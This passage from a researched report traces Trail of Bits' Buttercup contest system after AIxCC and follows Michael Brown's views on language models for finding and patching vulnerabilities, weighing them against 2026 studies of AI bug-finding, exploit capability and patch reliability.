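Chin and colleagues come mostly from Team Atlanta's university, and their paper introduces their own remedy, a common framework called OSS-CRS. They moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts into it, which took between one and a little over four days' work each. On a single machine, with $50 of model credit and 24 hours per project, the resulting system found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Maintainers had fixed three by the time of writing. This is good evidence that a contest system can be useful elsewhere, though it concerns Atlantis rather than Buttercup.

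### Real bugs and later use

Buttercup found at least one real vulnerability during the final, meaning one that the organisers had not planted. The total for all teams is uncertain. DARPA announced 18, Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues. Some of those 27 were not security problems. For instance, the Apache POI project warns users to expect any type of error when the software processes a document, so an input that merely causes an error doesn't count as a vulnerability.

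After the final, Trail of Bits wrote that DARPA and ARPA-H had offered each team another $200,000 to integrate its system into critical software. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that a team could earn up to $10,000 per project, so it had to work on at least 20 projects to receive the full $200,000. By the end of the scheme in March 2026, the seven teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, and the government had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million available. Buttercup's share of these totals is unknown.

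Other teams' later results are easier to trace than Buttercup's. Woeste credits FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, with 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, 36 of them already patched. Team Atlanta found 25 through OSS-CRS, and the team 42-b3yond-6ug found 22 in the Linux kernel and other software. Woeste names no later find by Buttercup, and the project page listed none in June 2026, though Trail of Bits would have had every reason to list them there. Some finds may be unpublished or counted in the joint total, but there is no public record of a specific vulnerability that Buttercup has found outside the contest.

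Trail of Bits has had more visible success with a different system. Cybersecurity Dive describes the company's work with the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices as the biggest success so far in bringing the finalists' work to critical infrastructure. Brown said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities. But medical device software usually comes as binary code, without the source code that Buttercup needs, so the company built an entirely new system, which may draw on what the team learned in the contest.

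Theori now sells its system under the name Xint. Trail of Bits has chosen not to sell Buttercup, and its director of research and development, Trent Brunson, told Cybersecurity Dive that selling it would "fundamentally" change the company. Buttercup therefore depends on the maintenance money and on outside interest. In June 2026 the project page still offered the code to anyone, but the newest event listed there was a talk from November 2025. Brown has since moved to RunSybil, and it is unclear how much work Trail of Bits still puts into Buttercup.

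Buttercup's patcher, which Brown considers the team's biggest success, may yet be used more widely. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) announced that OSS-CRS had joined OpenSSF in April 2026. In May 2026, OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* listed the patcher among the components planned for OSS-CRS. Parts of Atlantis and of Theori's system were already available.

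## Brown's views on language models, attackers and defenders

Brown was sceptical of language models well before he built a system around them. In 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on national AI priorities. Brown and Heidy Khlaaf, who directed Trail of Bits' engineering work on machine-learning assurance, jointly wrote all of the company's reply. Its passages on finding vulnerabilities are closest to Brown's research.

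### The doubts of 2023

In *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, Brown and Khlaaf called language models "poorly suited for vulnerability discovery and remediation", particularly for previously unseen flaws. One reason they gave was that developers had designed the models for human language, which works differently from a programming language even when the source code is easy to read.

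The other reason was memorisation, which Brown later raised as a concern about the contest's draft rules. Brown and Khlaaf wrote that the models did no better than random guessing on programs that nobody had published or discussed online.

They gave no source for that comparison. Their source for the general claim was a Trail of Bits test of two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-4, on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. That test is a narrow basis for judging all software, although few better ones existed at the time.

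They had more hope for graph-based models, which treat a program as a network whose links show how its parts depend on each other. They wrote that these models beat conventional scanners on certain classes of vulnerability. Their evidence was VulChecker, a tool Brown had helped build at Georgia Tech, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

They also distrusted code written by language models. An earlier study had found that the coding assistant Copilot produced vulnerable code about 40% of the time, which they blamed on bugs in its training data. They thought models could help with smaller jobs, such as summarising code or predicting build errors, as long as someone with security expertise checked the results.

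### Diminishing returns from conventional tools

In the same submission, Brown and Khlaaf also argued that research on conventional program analysis had already reached diminishing returns. They said that advances were rare and took a lot of effort, that people still had to check nearly every alert by hand, and that whole classes of vulnerability still needed a human expert. By contrast, they said, developers could improve an AI-based detector by giving it better training data.

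He repeated the argument in an interview at DEF CON in 2024. According to Trail of Bits' *Inside DEF CON*, which summarises the interview in the company's words, he linked it to the slowing of Moore's law, the long, steady growth in computing power. Conventional tools could no longer rely on that growth, but AI systems could use cloud computing and graphics chips. He also said there were too few specialists for the growing number of "fuzzy" security problems, and that AI could take on some of them.

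This argument was for machine learning in general, alone or combined with conventional tools, so Brown could hold it and still think language models were the wrong kind of machine learning for the job.

### What the contest changed

Brown told OpenSSF that at one point he expected the whole contest to rely too much on AI and "fall on its face", which would have let him say he had warned everyone. Instead, Buttercup's patch rate was much higher than he had expected in both the semifinal and the final. The seeds that the models wrote for the fuzzer also surprised him. He told Unsupervised Learning that he had not expected the models to be very good at patching or writing seeds, but had to use them because the system had to be autonomous. He came away with "a bit of a healthier respect" for them.

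The OpenSSF interview came out in February 2026, but Brown must have recorded it around September 2025, because he mentioned in it that the standalone Buttercup had been available for about a month. His comments therefore predate the models of 2026. Buttercup had started with the GPT-3 and Claude 3 series and moved to the fourth generation of each for the final.

Brown qualified his praise, saying that the models had already been trained on the open-source code they were patching and that their tasks were small. He compared a model to a junior developer, who would probably make a mess of a whole application but can often fix a single bug. He gave much of the credit to how his team had divided up the problem and to the engineering that connected the parts.

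Brown's opinion of models' bug-finding changed less. He still thought they were poor at producing a crashing input just by reading a program's code. He told Unsupervised Learning that they read source code in "a really shallow way", as if it were ordinary language, when what matters is how the machine behaves once the program runs.

He also described two tests for whether a problem suits AI. First, the model needs enough examples to learn from, which rules out something like the firmware of an obscure chip. Second, the answers should follow a pattern. House prices do, because every house has a floor area and larger ones tend to cost more. Vulnerabilities share few such features. A flaw that lets one website send forged requests to another has almost nothing in common with a memory error in a home router. Brown called such problems "non-differentiable", meaning there is no smooth curve for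 a training method to follow towards a good answer.

The second check is less convincing for language models, because they are trained to predict the next piece of text, and that process is differentiable whatever the text is about. The same objection would apply to patching, since fixes vary as much as flaws do, but Brown had just seen models patch flaws well.

### Language models and fuzzers in 2026

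The most direct test of Brown's opinion is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. It compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines. Big Sleep is a language-model agent that reviews new code changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 178 reports labelled as vulnerabilities and Big Sleep filed 95. Many were duplicates or described intended behaviour. Fuzzilli's reports included crashes from the same bug with slightly different stack traces, a problem Buttercup also had when sorting its crashes. Groß therefore counted only unique vulnerabilities that had led to a fix, which left 45 for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli.

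A language-model system now does slightly better than a specialised fuzzer at a job Brown thought models did badly, and on software that Google had already fuzzed heavily. He may still be right about the narrower case he was discussing, which was simply showing a model some code and asking what would crash it, because Big Sleep is an agent built for this work. But his 2025 opinion is out of date as a guide to what language models can contribute to bug-finding.

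His case for using both methods has held up well. In the comparison, only 25% of the vulnerabilities were found by both. Groß thinks this count misses some overlap, and in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. Even then, a large share could be found by only one method, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison covers a single program and leaves out cost, which was very important to Brown's design.

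### Bugs that do not crash anything

Logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own rules but keeps running, are much harder for fuzzers to find. If the photo program showed each picture with the title of the previous one, no sanitizer would detect the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using a language model to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

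The test used 21 known bugs from the database SQLite and three libraries for images or compression. In one version the model, Claude Mythos 5, received only the code. In the other, the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives these results:

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
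|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model argues informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| A fuzzer with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program reach a particular point. When told the rule, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code for this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them. This result counts somewhat against Brown's preference for pairing models with conventional tools like this one. But the contest rewarded flaws that caused crashes, and fuzzers are at a disadvantage when there is no crash to detect.

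The two columns also support Brown's view that models do best when they start from an established fact. Telling the model the rule raised the score from 11 to 20 for code review and from 8 to 21 for informal proofs. The experiment does not settle his complaint about invented bugs, because the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and the score counted the bugs it found without subtracting wrong guesses.

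Results also depended heavily on the model. With code review and no stated rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, around the time Brown spoke to OpenSSF. His low opinion of unaided bug-finding was probably fair then but was out of date about a year later.

### Memorisation and the diminishing-returns argument

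Memorisation might explain some of those rediscoveries, since the bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, but it cannot explain the discovery of unpublished flaws. Pogorelec reports that in a separate round, Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and a part of the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox.

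Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) goes further, reporting that an unreleased model built five attack chains. One ran an attacker's code in Chrome after a single click, and another did so on Linux without any action by the user. Familiarity with open-source code may have helped with those two, but it explains less about a third, a remote attack on Windows, whose source code is not public. The 2023 claim that language models are poorly suited to finding new vulnerabilities is now wrong.

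The claim about diminishing returns has held up better. Language models have found large numbers of bugs in software that fuzzers had worked on for years, which suggests that conventional tools were missing many of them. The 37 vulnerabilities Fuzzilli found show that a good fuzzer is still worth running, but Brown and Khlaaf were talking about research into better tools, not the value of existing ones.

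They were wrong about what would fill the gap. They had favoured graph-based models, but Buttercup used language models to generate seeds and patches, and language models produced all the 2026 AI results above.

Some older techniques have also become more useful when combined with AI, as Brown predicted in 2024. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has a certain property, used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

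### Patches in 2026

Patching surprised Brown most, but later evidence of the models' patching ability is less favorable. Mierczuk and colleagues expected more than 30% of AI patches for new vulnerabilities to fail or introduce another flaw, and wrote that the results exceeded their expectations "in concerning ways". The podcaster Josh Bressers interviewed one of them, Keith Hoodlet, and summed up the finding in the interview's title, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026).

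Hoodlet told Bressers that tests on older bugs overstate models' success because the solutions are often in the training data. His team therefore chose six vulnerabilities that became public between late March and mid-May 2026. The models could still try to look up the official fix, so the researchers checked for this and left those attempts out of the success rate.

The study used recent bugs, so a model couldn't recall the fixes, but it may still be familiar with the programs. Brown's caveat was about that familiarity, and the study doesn't remove it, because Chrome and the Linux kernel are as familiar to the models as the contest's projects were. Most of the contest's planted bugs had no published fix either. The study's lower success rate is therefore probably due more to its stricter marking and its harder bugs, whose official fixes all changed several files, functions or paths through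 the code.

The two models graded each other's patches as well as their own, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. A mistake that both models overlooked might therefore have gone unnoticed.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. They recommend narrow tasks and supervision by engineers who know the code. Brown would agree about narrow tasks, but the contest did not allow supervision. In 2023 he advised having someone with security expertise check a model's code, which fits these results better than a pipeline that runs from crash to patch without a person.

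Brown does not appear to have commented publicly on these findings. The contest's winning teams took part in a conference session on its lessons, RSAC's *Automated Cyber Defense* (2026), but the published abstract attributes no views to him. His move to RunSybil suggests that he still expects AI to be useful for finding flaws, but it is little evidence of whether he would now give language models a larger role than he did in Buttercup.

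### Attackers and defenders

Brown has said much less about the balance between attackers and defenders than about how to design a system. His clearest statements on the subject are the warnings in the 2023 submission and a short contribution to a DARPA podcast two years later.

In 2023, Brown and Khlaaf warned that AI could reduce the skill needed for an attack. Language models already helped people write convincing phishing messages without the usual spelling mistakes. Brown and Khlaaf were more concerned about vulnerabilities that were already public. When a developer releases a patch, attackers can learn about the flaw, but many users take weeks or months to install the update. During that time, an advanced or specialised model could help an unskilled attacker write a working exploit and use it on many systems. They were particularly worried about critical infrastructure.

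They asked the government, universities and industry to develop systematic evaluations of what AI systems can do in cybersecurity, since no existing method was adequate. They wanted these evaluations done before any risk assessment, because nobody can judge whether a system's risk is tolerable without knowing what it can do. They also asked for research funding, both for AI that finds vulnerabilities and for countermeasures. One idea was to watermark the output of language models, so that investigators could trace an exploit or a piece of malware to the model that generated it. But an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer could leave the watermark out.

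By 2025 Brown was more optimistic. In a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), he said that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. He said the promise of AI had long been that it would give defenders the scale to shift that balance back towards them, and "today that promise was finally delivered on". His reasons were that the contest's systems could find and patch real vulnerabilities at a price almost any organisation could afford, and that anyone could run Buttercup on a laptop. DARPA reported an average cost in the final of about $152 per successful task, and an average time of 45 minutes to patch a vulnerability.

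Low cost isn't enough for a defender if the attacker needs only one opening. If a program has 20 exploitable flaws and the defender has a 95% chance of fixing each one, the chance of fixing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per flaw, it is still only about 82%.

Brown also argues that partial success is valuable, because a defender doesn't have to fix everything to make an attack harder. He told Unsupervised Learning that he used to teach pilots about the kill chain, the series of steps that must all succeed before an enemy can shoot down an aircraft. A break-in to a database works the same way. If an attack has four steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 24% of the time. A patch that blocks any one step reduces that to zero, though the attacker may find another route.

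*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's new model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Brown and Khlaaf had asked for this kind of evaluation, although the developer carried it out on its own model. Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

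Microsoft was one of them. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April alone. A manager told colleagues that it was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that three security leaders had described the same problem across the industry less than two weeks before the model's announcement.

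This supports Brown's emphasis on patching, because a list of 231 bugs does not protect anybody until the bugs are fixed. It also shows why the reliability of AI patches matters. If engineers have to examine every patch closely, their time limits how many bugs get fixed, even if a model can write the patches cheaply.

The case for free tools is weaker than it looked in 2025. Buttercup is free to download, but its results depend on the language models it uses, and not all volunteer maintainers had access to Mythos Preview when Microsoft did. Attackers can also download Buttercup. Its patcher mainly helps defenders, but its fuzzer and seed generator would help anyone looking for a flaw. An attacker would still need to do more work to turn a crash into a working exploit.

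Automated patching tools such as Buttercup can shorten the time it takes to write a fix, but the attacks that worried Brown and Khlaaf in 2023 happen after the fix exists and before users install it.
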